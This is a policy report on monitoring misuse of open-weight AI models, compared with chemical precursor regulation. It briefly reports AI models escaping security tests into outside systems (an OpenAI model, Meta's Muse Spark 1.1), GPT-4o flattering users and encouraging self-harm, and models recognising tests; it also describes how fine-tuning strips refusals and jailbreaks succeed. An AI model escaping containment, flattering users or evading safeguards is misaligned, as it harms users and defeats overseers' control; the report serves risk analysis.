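# Monitoring misuse of AI models after their weights are published: methods, duties and lessons from chemical control

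## What developers stop seeing once weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. People with a copy can run it on their own machines, alter it and share it, and the developer can no longer see what they do. Most use it for ordinary tasks, such as writing code or translating documents, but a few use it to make abuse images or to look for ways to break into other people's networks. Monitoring misuse means detecting it and stopping it after the developer has lost its usual means of doing either. The chemical trade has faced a related problem for decades, because some substances used to make medicines and plastics are also used to make illegal drugs and explosives. Its regulators have already tried many of the measures that people now propose for AI.

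### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a fairly short program, f, and a very long list of numbers, θ, called weights or parameters. Given a text x, the program carries out a sequence of arithmetic steps using the weights to compute f(x; θ), an estimate of what should come next. Training is the slow and expensive search for a good θ. Developers who publish θ usually publish f too, and anyone who has both has a working model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

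Publishing a model's weights means putting them on a website for download. Developers often keep the rest private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This omission matters to anyone who wants to rebuild or study a model, but it makes little difference to monitoring, because a person needs only the weights and the program that runs them to use the model where the developer can't see it.

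A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, so every request passes through machines it controls. It can log requests and search the logs for signs of misuse, refuse to answer, suspend accounts, or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with the situation of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the faulty copies would have kept working.

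### One model, many hands

GLM-5.2 is a convenient example. The Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

Z.ai sells access to the model from its own servers, where it has all the powers of a closed developer. It also put the weights on Hugging Face, a hub (a website that stores models and offers them for download). A modifier may download the model and train it further on new data, merge it with another model or compress it. Any such change produces a derivative. An inference host (a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them) may then offer the original or the derivative to paying customers. One of those customers might build an application on it,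 such as a coding assistant, and the application's users then type requests.

Few copies pass through all these parties. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing company GitHub, describes a chain in which steps run in parallel, repeat or drop out, and in which one company may hold several roles at once. CAISI's own test involved a short chain. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on cloud servers that CAISI controlled, and sent nothing to Z.ai's service or to any outside host. They then had the model build exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) for known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. A criminal group could do the same, and Z.ai could not tell the two apart because it would have no log of either.

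| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own servers | Accounts, requests, answers | A request, an account, or a whole version of the model |
| Developer, after publication | Download counts, public derivatives, whatever others report | New downloads from its own page; no copy that people already hold |
| Hub | Who uploads, how each model is described, how often people download it | Listing and download on that site |
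| Modifier | Its own changes and training data | Publication of its own derivative |
| Inference host | Customers, payments and requests, unless it has promised to keep no records | A request, a customer, or a model on its servers |
| Application builder | What users do inside the product | A feature or a user |
| End user with a private copy | Everything | Everything, if the user wishes to |

Control passes to whoever runs the model locally. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that these organisations must handle logging, monitoring and access control themselves. A bank will do so for its own reasons, but an attacker has no reason to.

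Still, much open-weight use runs through companies that could monitor it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that one inference host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), about twice what OpenAI's paid interface for developers had handled at the end of March. Partnership on AI observes that a host that runs models for its users can monitor them much as an application builder can. The volume at hosts shows where most people go, but the people most important to find have the strongest reason to go elsewhere.

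The means of preventing misuse are also spread across several parties. In Partnership on AI's example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, the developer can screen its training data, a modifier can add content filters, a hub can take down models built for the purpose, and an application builder can give victims a way to report. Each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. Casper and colleagues add that these parties are often in different countries, which makes it even harder to determine who is accountable for a given harm.

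### Why safeguards do not bring control back

When Z.ai launched the successor model, GLM-5.3, the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that its protections included systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems are separate programs, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls such tools trivial to disable, but recommends them as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and as ready-made parts for honest developers.

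Training a model to refuse is less sturdy than it looks, because the refusals are in θ, which the downloader can change. AISI reported that a few dozen training examples could undo the methods then available within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a family of techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Undoing these safeguards therefore takes far less effort than the developer put into the model, which was trained on trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training will defeat any safeguard, and that developers can at best hope to make the job burdensome. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data holds up better against further training.

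A future GLM model could refuse every request in published tests of its safeguards and remain just as exposed to someone willing to retrain it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because it tried only prompting and did not alter the model's weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the newer model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those of the Claude models tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution, but this hardly affects the point about retraining.

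The developer also cannot rely on acting after problems appear. It can halt downloads to slow the spread and offer a safer replacement, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it for as long as they like.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on what the published models can do. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate rests on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to work for an expert with ten years' experience, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take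 a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it had few of them and because a model may stall there from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

Later figures agree fairly well. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written in October for the research group Epoch AI, Barry matched GLM-5.3 with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June.

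The lag is shorter for general abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each open model a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown by the 29 days that had passed, to 93. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so all such figures measure only the lag behind publicly available closed models, and the lag behind private ones may be longer.

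A lag of only months can also mean a wide gap in ability when the leading models are improving fast. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a joint British and American test from July in which an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%. Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind open models are. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

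So the lag is uncertain by some months in either direction, but it is still short. AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before a given level of hacking skill becomes available without safeguards. Anthropic used such an interval in 2026 by giving its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano and colleagues were writing that similarly capable open models had arrived. Price does little to deter attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

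### What openness is good for

AISI documents the risks of open-weight models in detail, but it also states their benefits clearly. An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own task, pay only for computing, and rely on the model staying the same, because nobody else can change or retire it. Researchers can study the weights themselves, which some kinds of safety research require. Mozilla gives the examples of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it.

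Defenders of computer systems are among those who benefit from open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but safety restrictions kept these models from examining some of the malicious code. The company finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model.

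Several of these benefits exist because the developer cannot see how copies are used, which is also what defeats monitoring. This protects a hospital that keeps patient records on its own server as well as an attacker who keeps his targets on his. A measure that restored the developer's view of every copy would take away much of what lawful users want from open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that limits on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that developers cannot recall a downloaded model, but concludes that the United States should build safer open models and not leave the field to China. Neither argument shows that published models are harmless, but both mean that a duty must be justified by what it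 would prevent, given that capable models are already in circulation.

### The comparison with chemicals

A precursor is a chemical that can be used to make a drug, an explosive or a weapon, and that usually has lawful uses as well. Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and a precursor of methamphetamine. Acetic anhydride is used to make cigarette filters, aspirin and heroin. Nearly all trade in precursors is lawful, and a consignment may pass from manufacturer to broker to wholesaler to factory, often across several borders. A small share ends up in unlawful use, which regulators call diversion.

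An open-weight model is in much the same position, and chemical law has had a long time to respond to it. The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking requires governments to monitor international trade in listed precursors, with companies keeping records and reporting suspicious orders. Many countries also make suppliers check a buyer's identity before shipping. The comparison is useful because these duties have a record of success and failure, but it fails in three ways.

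A trafficker who uses up a drum of chemicals needs another, but a model works as well after a million uses as it did before.

A chemical supplier can check a buyer again at each delivery. Suppose each check has a one in five chance of catching a dishonest buyer. A trafficker who needs ten deliveries then has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of getting through all ten, while someone who needs to download a model's weights only once has an 80% chance of getting through.

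And a stolen share of a chemical is only a share. Whoever diverts one drum in a hundred has one per cent of the stock, but one copied file is the whole model, and its holder can give it to everyone else. This makes even a strict check weak. Let it catch nine dishonest applicants in ten, and let twenty of them try. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, after which all twenty can have the model. (The sum assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones would not quite be.)

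Two facts weaken the contrast with chemicals. Models go out of date, so a person who wants the best one must come back for each new release. Running a large model also continually uses up computing power, which most people rent. An inference host that sells computing by the token is therefore somewhat like a chemical supplier with a repeat customer. Computing use is harder to monitor for smaller models that can run on a consumer's graphics card. Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

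### Five questions for any duty

Lawmakers can place a duty on any party in the table, and that party is then the duty-holder. Whether the duty is worth having depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can the duty-holder see the misuse? A company cannot report what never crosses its servers.
2. Can it act on what it sees? A developer may learn of a harmful derivative and have no power over the site that offers it.
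3. Can an outsider check that it did? Otherwise a careless company and a diligent one look alike.
4. How cheaply can a misuser evade the duty? The cost might be a false name, a move to another website, or a rack of processors, and these are very different obstacles.
5. What does it cost lawful users, in money, delay, privacy or lost research?

A rule could require inference hosts to keep logs and suspend customers who are preparing computer break-ins. The host can see the requests and cut the customer off, and an inspector could test compliance by posing as a bad customer. To evade the rule, customers would have to find a laxer host or set up a private server, which will stop some people and inconvenience others. Lawful customers would lose some confidentiality, which may be a serious loss for those handling medical or legal files. Z.ai could not follow the same rule for copies of GLM-5.2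 that others have downloaded, because it cannot see the requests sent to those copies or cut off the people using them.

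## Deciding which models and which companies carry duties

To impose a duty, lawmakers must first define the products that trigger it. Drug control mainly relies on a list of named chemicals, while AI law mostly goes by the amount of computation used to train a model. Both methods let companies work out in advance whether the law applies to them, but they also leave out products about as dangerous as the ones they cover. Regulators of drug precursors have been struggling with this problem for well over a decade.

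### How a chemical gets onto the UN lists

Article 12 of the 1988 convention provides for two lists of precursors, Table I and Table II. A government or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a thirteen-member body that monitors the drug treaties, can propose adding a chemical by sending evidence to the UN Secretary-General. INCB then assesses whether illicit drug makers use the chemical frequently and whether the resulting drugs do enough harm to justify international action. It also considers how important the chemical's lawful uses are and how easily illicit drug makers could switch to something else. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member governments, decides whether to list the chemical. It must accept INCB's scientific findings, and listing requires a two-thirds majority. The listing takes full effect 180 days after governments receive notice of it.

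This procedure imposes controls only after there is evidence of harm. Its great strength is that a listing binds almost every country. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) counts 191 states and the EU as parties to the convention.

Each party sets the duties for listed substances in its own law. The EU sorts scheduled substances into four categories, described in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which argues for new rules. Category 1 holds the chemicals that supply the core of a drug's molecule, and companies need a licence to deal in them. Solvents and other bulk chemicals carry lighter duties because many industries need them. Around 4,000 companies hold a licence or registration, and an estimated 92% of them are small or medium-sized.

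A company's duties also depend on what it does with a chemical. A firm that trades in Category 1 substances must secure its premises and report thefts, but a firm that only uses them in its own factory does not have the same obligations. The European Commission calls this a potential loophole, since a thief can steal from either.

### How drug makers moved off the list

A designer precursor is a close chemical relative of a scheduled substance, made to fall outside the list, with no known lawful use except in research. BMK, a fragrance ingredient and amphetamine precursor, has been in the EU's strictest category since the 1990s. Relatives of BMK began to appear around 2010. The EU listed one, APAAN, in late 2013, and seizures of it then dropped sharply. Another, APAA, emerged in 2018. Traffickers expected the EU to list it too and quickly turned to a third, MAPA. The EU listed both in 2020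 and seizures of both declined, but traffickers already had replacements ready. The EU listed two more relatives in 2022 and 2023.

The drops suggest that each listing worked against the chemical it named. Police and customs officers can seize a listed substance more easily than an unlisted one, so if traffickers had kept using APAAN at the same rate, seizures should have risen. But according to the European Commission, a listing can easily take a year, including two months in which the European Parliament and the member states may object, and traffickers need less time than that to find a related chemical to replace it.

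Seizures across the EU of key precursors, meaning Category 1 substances and their designer relatives, show the result:

| Year | Designer (tonnes) | Traditional (tonnes) | Designer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 80% |
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 59% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

The European Commission's figures only partly support its conclusion that designer precursors rapidly replaced traditional ones. The designer share of seizures was already 80% in 2012, fell below half in 2015 after the APAAN listing, and then climbed to 90%. Officers also seized about three times as much traditional precursor in 2023 as in 2012. Seizures depend on how hard officers look and on a few very large shipments, so a single year's figure is weak evidence. Even so, the figures as a whole suggest that the list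 of controlled chemicals did not keep up with designer precursors.

The EU listed two relatives of BMK in 2020, but they remained widely available, which the European Commission attributes to the lack of an international listing. The UN added them to its lists only in 2024. This matters for AI because AI laws are mostly regional.

### Longer lists and vaguer powers

The obvious fix is to list a whole chemical family at once. In March 2024 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs added a group of derivatives of known precursors to Table I. Nobody had detected most of them, so they did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use in drug-making, but every member voted in favour. The United States, Canada and China go further in their national laws and control some families without limit.

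Regulators who control a family of chemicals must decide how broadly to define it, and that choice involves a trade-off. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the EU's two existing ones. Its impact assessment compared a narrower list of up to about 200 designer precursors with a broader list of 300 to 400. The broader list would probably go longer without revision, but it would also include more substances for which someone might later find a lawful use. Under either approach, the EU would generally ban the listed designer precursors but let researchers notify the authorities of a lawful use or apply for a licence.

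Longer lists take up honest companies' time. The European Commission expects to add about 30 more designer precursors under the present rules, and assumes that each of some 1,200 licensed companies will spend an hour and a half checking whether it handles each new one. At €35.65 an hour, that comes to about €64,000 per substance, or a one-off €1.9 million for all 30. This is small for an industry of that size, but each new listing requires more checks while its benefit fades, a contrast for which the report cites a 2025 article by Blemings and Cunningham on methamphetamine precursors.

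The evidence that listing chemicals by family works comes mostly from finished drugs. The United States controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2018, and China followed in 2019. The US Department of Justice later testified that new variants had reached the market much more slowly. This is encouraging, but the department helps enforce the rule. Estimates for precursors are less reliable. According to annexes by the European Commission, its own scrutiny board asked for proof of an estimated 60% cut in the precursors available to drug makers, and officials responded by explaining the method and stressing its limits.

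Regulators can also monitor chemicals without scheduling them. INCB keeps a surveillance list of non-scheduled chemicals, with broad definitions that cover common derivatives, and the EU has a voluntary monitoring list. Neither list creates a legal duty. National authorities show the EU's list only to companies they trust, so many firms that handle the chemicals on it never see it.

A catch-all clause lets authorities act on a suspicious deal in a chemical that is on no list. The EU's clause has largely failed. Member states may adopt such powers but don't have to, and few have. In the states that did, officials found it hard to gather enough evidence when the substance was formally legal. The clause on external trade also lets officials stop a shipment but not seize it, so the trafficker may get the goods back. Both broader options in the 2025 assessment would make national measures compulsory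 for external trade.

The EU still lists chemicals individually. EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency, announced controls on nine more precursors, eight of them linked to a group of stimulants called synthetic cathinones. EUDA assessed the nine in 2025, and the controls applied from 18 September 2026. Authorities in the EU dismantled 53 cathinone production sites in 2023.

### Counting operations

AI laws seldom name models. They use the amount of computing that went into training, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). A common estimate is

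C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must then

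- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy or the summary. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use.

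No part of the exemption applies to a model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, although its provider may argue that it is an exception. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, keep the weights secure and report serious incidents. Securing the weights does little once anyone can download them, but testing is still useful because the provider can do it before release.

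The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its abilities, its reach among users and other criteria. This power resembles the catch-all clause for chemicals. Customs officers had trouble proving anything about an unfamiliar powder. Evidence about an open-weight model should be easier to get if someone looks for it, because anyone can download the model and test it.

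A company that alters someone else's model may become a provider itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) summarises the test as whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines of July 2025 base this test on computing, so a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original figure use a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ for any other.

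California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more computing than that, and later rounds of training count towards the total. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has used that much computing itself or intends to. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights, so most open-weight developers avoid these duties only because the threshold is so high.

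### What a count of operations misses

The amount of computing used to train a model is an unreliable guide to what the model can do, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Over time, a fixed computing threshold therefore covers fewer of the models with a given ability.

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take 9 × 10²⁵ in the second, which is below California's threshold. By the fourth year it would take 10²⁵, and the EU's presumption would no longer apply either, even though the model could write exploits just as well. At this rate, a developer that reaches a given level seven months after the leaders needs only about half the computing, and most leading open-weight developers are roughly that far behind.

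The drift resembles the move to designer precursors, where traffickers choose an unlisted chemical to escape the list. But it needs no bad intent, because a developer's models can fall below a threshold simply as the developer gets better at training them. It would therefore be wrong to treat models just under the threshold as suspect, the way customs officers can treat a chemical with no lawful use.

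Outsiders also find the figure hard to check when a developer does not publish it. A regulator who relied on outside estimates might pursue models that the law does not cover or miss models that it does. Without those estimates, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's own records.

Thresholds still have advantages. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use, so it can prepare, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. The EU's threshold is sounder than California's because it is lower and because officials can designate a model that falls below it. They can also change the number without a new law, which matters because a threshold that isn't updated will miss more models every year. In California, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature.

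### American and Chinese rules without a threshold

An American executive order of June 2026 instead told officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can volunteer them for government testing before release.

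Testing a model's abilities avoids the problems of counting operations, and secrecy keeps developers from training a model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also makes the rule hard to plan for or dispute. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, points out that the order gives no standard for designation, so developers can do little to challenge a designation. Companies that are not sent the EU's voluntary monitoring list have a similar problem, because they cannot watch for items they do not know are on it.

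The White House AI review does not cover American open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported the exemption after a White House meeting with technology companies on 4 August. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cited people familiar with the plan in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026; "White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"). They said that the plan applied only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. An open-weight model that made a leap in ability might have to undergo review later, but people might already have downloaded it by then.

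MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks it makes no sense to exempt open-weight models from the review. MacCarthy's example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them would exempt the newer model from a review that its predecessor would face.

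Testing an open-weight model is useful even though users can strip its safeguards, because the review measures what the model can do. The result is most useful before publication, when the developer can still decide not to release the model. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to the common objection that removable safeguards make testing pointless, arguing that users can strip closed models too, by training them further or using their outputs to train another model. But the developer of a closed model can still cut off the customer. MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail the review, and to enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies.

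The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, seems to make no distinction between open and closed models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary two-page text that creates no new legal requirements. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should

- run internal controls on what a model can do and how it behaves;
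- have an internal team check those controls;
- hire an outside auditor;
- give a committee of the board oversight of the rest.

All four are possible for an open-weight model before publication, but the monitoring cannot follow copies afterwards.

The accord covers some companies that publish weights, but not the developers whose open models are closest to the frontier. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Auditors are due by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews in January. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make the strongest Chinese open-weight models, are not on the list. Neither is Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison.

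In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Tse and colleagues cite the framework as recommending that developers and open-source communities write shared rules, warn users of the risks and security responsibilities of downloaded models, and specify prohibited uses. (They call it version 2.0, so the passage may predate the September edition.) Unlike the American texts, the recommendation addresses open-weight models directly, but compliance is voluntary, as with a surveillance list.

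### Sorting models by what they can do

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai. Their November 2026 framework sorts models into three zones by risk. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
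| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restricts access or releases the model in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in hacking or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

The green zone has the most demanding requirements. Refusal training counts for almost nothing, since retraining can undo it. In practice, a developer can put a model in the green zone only if it would be acceptably safe after someone had removed every safeguard. The developer therefore has to account for derivatives that do not exist yet, much as the UN did in 2024 when it listed chemicals that nobody had seen.

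Evaluators decide whether a model crosses the threshold by considering together where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three factors exceeds society's ability to withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer gives up control at release.

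They give evaluators a lot of work:

- Evaluators need full access to the weights and internal states of the model.
- They must attack it as a capable misuser would, by retraining, merging, compressing or editing it, to see what it can do at its worst.
- They must compare the result with what people could already do using existing tools and closed models, so that they measure only the added risk.
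- They must repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the methods, the tools the model can use or the way the developer releases it.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 would satisfy only part of this, since its staff prompted the model without altering it. Even if a team with a month and a modest budget fails to draw out a dangerous ability, a better-funded team may succeed. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that some models can now tell a test from real use, and that the usual tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are.

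Comparing each model with what already exists can also let the total risk keep rising, because each release can pass if it adds only a little risk to the one before. The framework calls for developers to review the accumulated trend periodically, but it does not specify how large a rise should stop a release.

My main doubt about the zones is that two competent teams could place the same model in different ones. The framework has no formula for weighing the four considerations, and the last depends on the country. Z.ai would also be judging its own products under rules it helped to write. An inspector can get a clear answer from a compute record, even if compute is the wrong thing to measure. Placing a model in a zone means judging the danger itself, and outsiders could trust that judgment only if someone independent made it.

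### One model under every rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, publishes the weights under a free licence and offers the model in both the EU and California. Tests show that the model is good at finding software flaws. Another company then trains it on a further 50 billion tokens of code, using 3 × 10²² operations, 1% of the original amount. The resulting model is better at exploiting flaws than the original and no longer refuses to do so.

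In the EU, the original counts as a general-purpose model because its training took more than 10²³ operations, but it stays below 10²⁵. Under the open-source exemption, its developer owes only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The second company would become a provider if it used a third of the computing used to train the original, or 10²⁴ operations, and it has used about 3% of that. If it could not find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would be a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², and the company would still fall just short.

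| Rule | Original developer | Maker of the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and data summary; more if the European Commission designates the model | Nothing as a model provider |
| California's act | Nothing | Nothing |
| US voluntary review | Nothing while the exemption lasts | Nothing while the exemption lasts |
| White House accord | Controls and audits, if it signed and the model counts as frontier | The same |
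| China's framework | Advice to warn users and specify prohibited uses | The same advice, if it publishes the derivative |
| Zones of Tse and colleagues | Worst-case tests, then a decision on release, if the model is near the frontier | Its own risk checks, suited to its role |

Only the zones address the derivative before the second company makes it, and they are voluntary. Designation by the European Commission would put testing duties on the original developer, which can no longer do anything about the second company's copy. The second company, which made the model more dangerous, would still have no duties as a provider.

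Training a larger model would add duties for its developer but not for a company that modifies it slightly. At 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer would lose the EU's open-source exemption and take on all the EU's systemic-risk duties. At 3 × 10²⁶, it would also come under California's act. In both cases, a company that added 1% more computing would fall below the EU's one-third test, and it would not be a frontier developer in California because it had not used enough computing itself.

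Lowering the one-third threshold would not help much. Researchers have undone safeguards by retraining models on roughly a hundred examples. At a thousand tokens per example, this would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations for this model, about 17 million times less than the EU's limit for the modifier. A processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish in ten minutes, if it had enough memory. A limit low enough to catch this would also classify every student who adapts a model for a course project as a provider.

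## Choosing how to release a model and screening who receives it

Besides publishing a model's weights or keeping them private, a developer that thinks the model may be dangerous can run it on its own servers, lend it to a few testers, or send the weights only to people it has approved. All three involve some customer screening, which means checking who a recipient is and what they want the product for before supplying it. The United States has screened the buyers of two medicines, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, since 1989, and researchers have measured the results unusually well.

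### Cold tablets and the gaps in the law

Ephedrine, like pseudoephedrine, is a decongestant and a precursor of methamphetamine. The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 made companies that sold bulk ephedrine powder identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders. The Act exempted finished medicines, so traffickers started buying tablets, and Congress then removed the exemption in stages.

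| Act | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Identity checks, records and reports for bulk powder | All finished medicines |
| 1993 | Controls on tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient, and registration of distributors | Pseudoephedrine tablets, and ephedrine mixed with other drugs |
| 1996 | Controls on both of these | Small blister packs sold in shops |
| 2005 | Identity checks, purchase limits and sales logs in shops | Small purchases by many people |

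Registration let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) screen the sellers themselves. A distributor needed the agency's approval to trade, and the agency could refuse or withdraw that approval without a criminal conviction.

### What happened when two suppliers closed

In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that it believed provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared figures, many of them from California, from before and after the closures. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from about 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

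The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no substantial drop in property or violent crime, even while the drug was scarce. Because the closures were sudden, it is hard to find another explanation for the initial fall. The recovery probably had several causes, and one may be that pseudoephedrine tablets were still largely uncontrolled.

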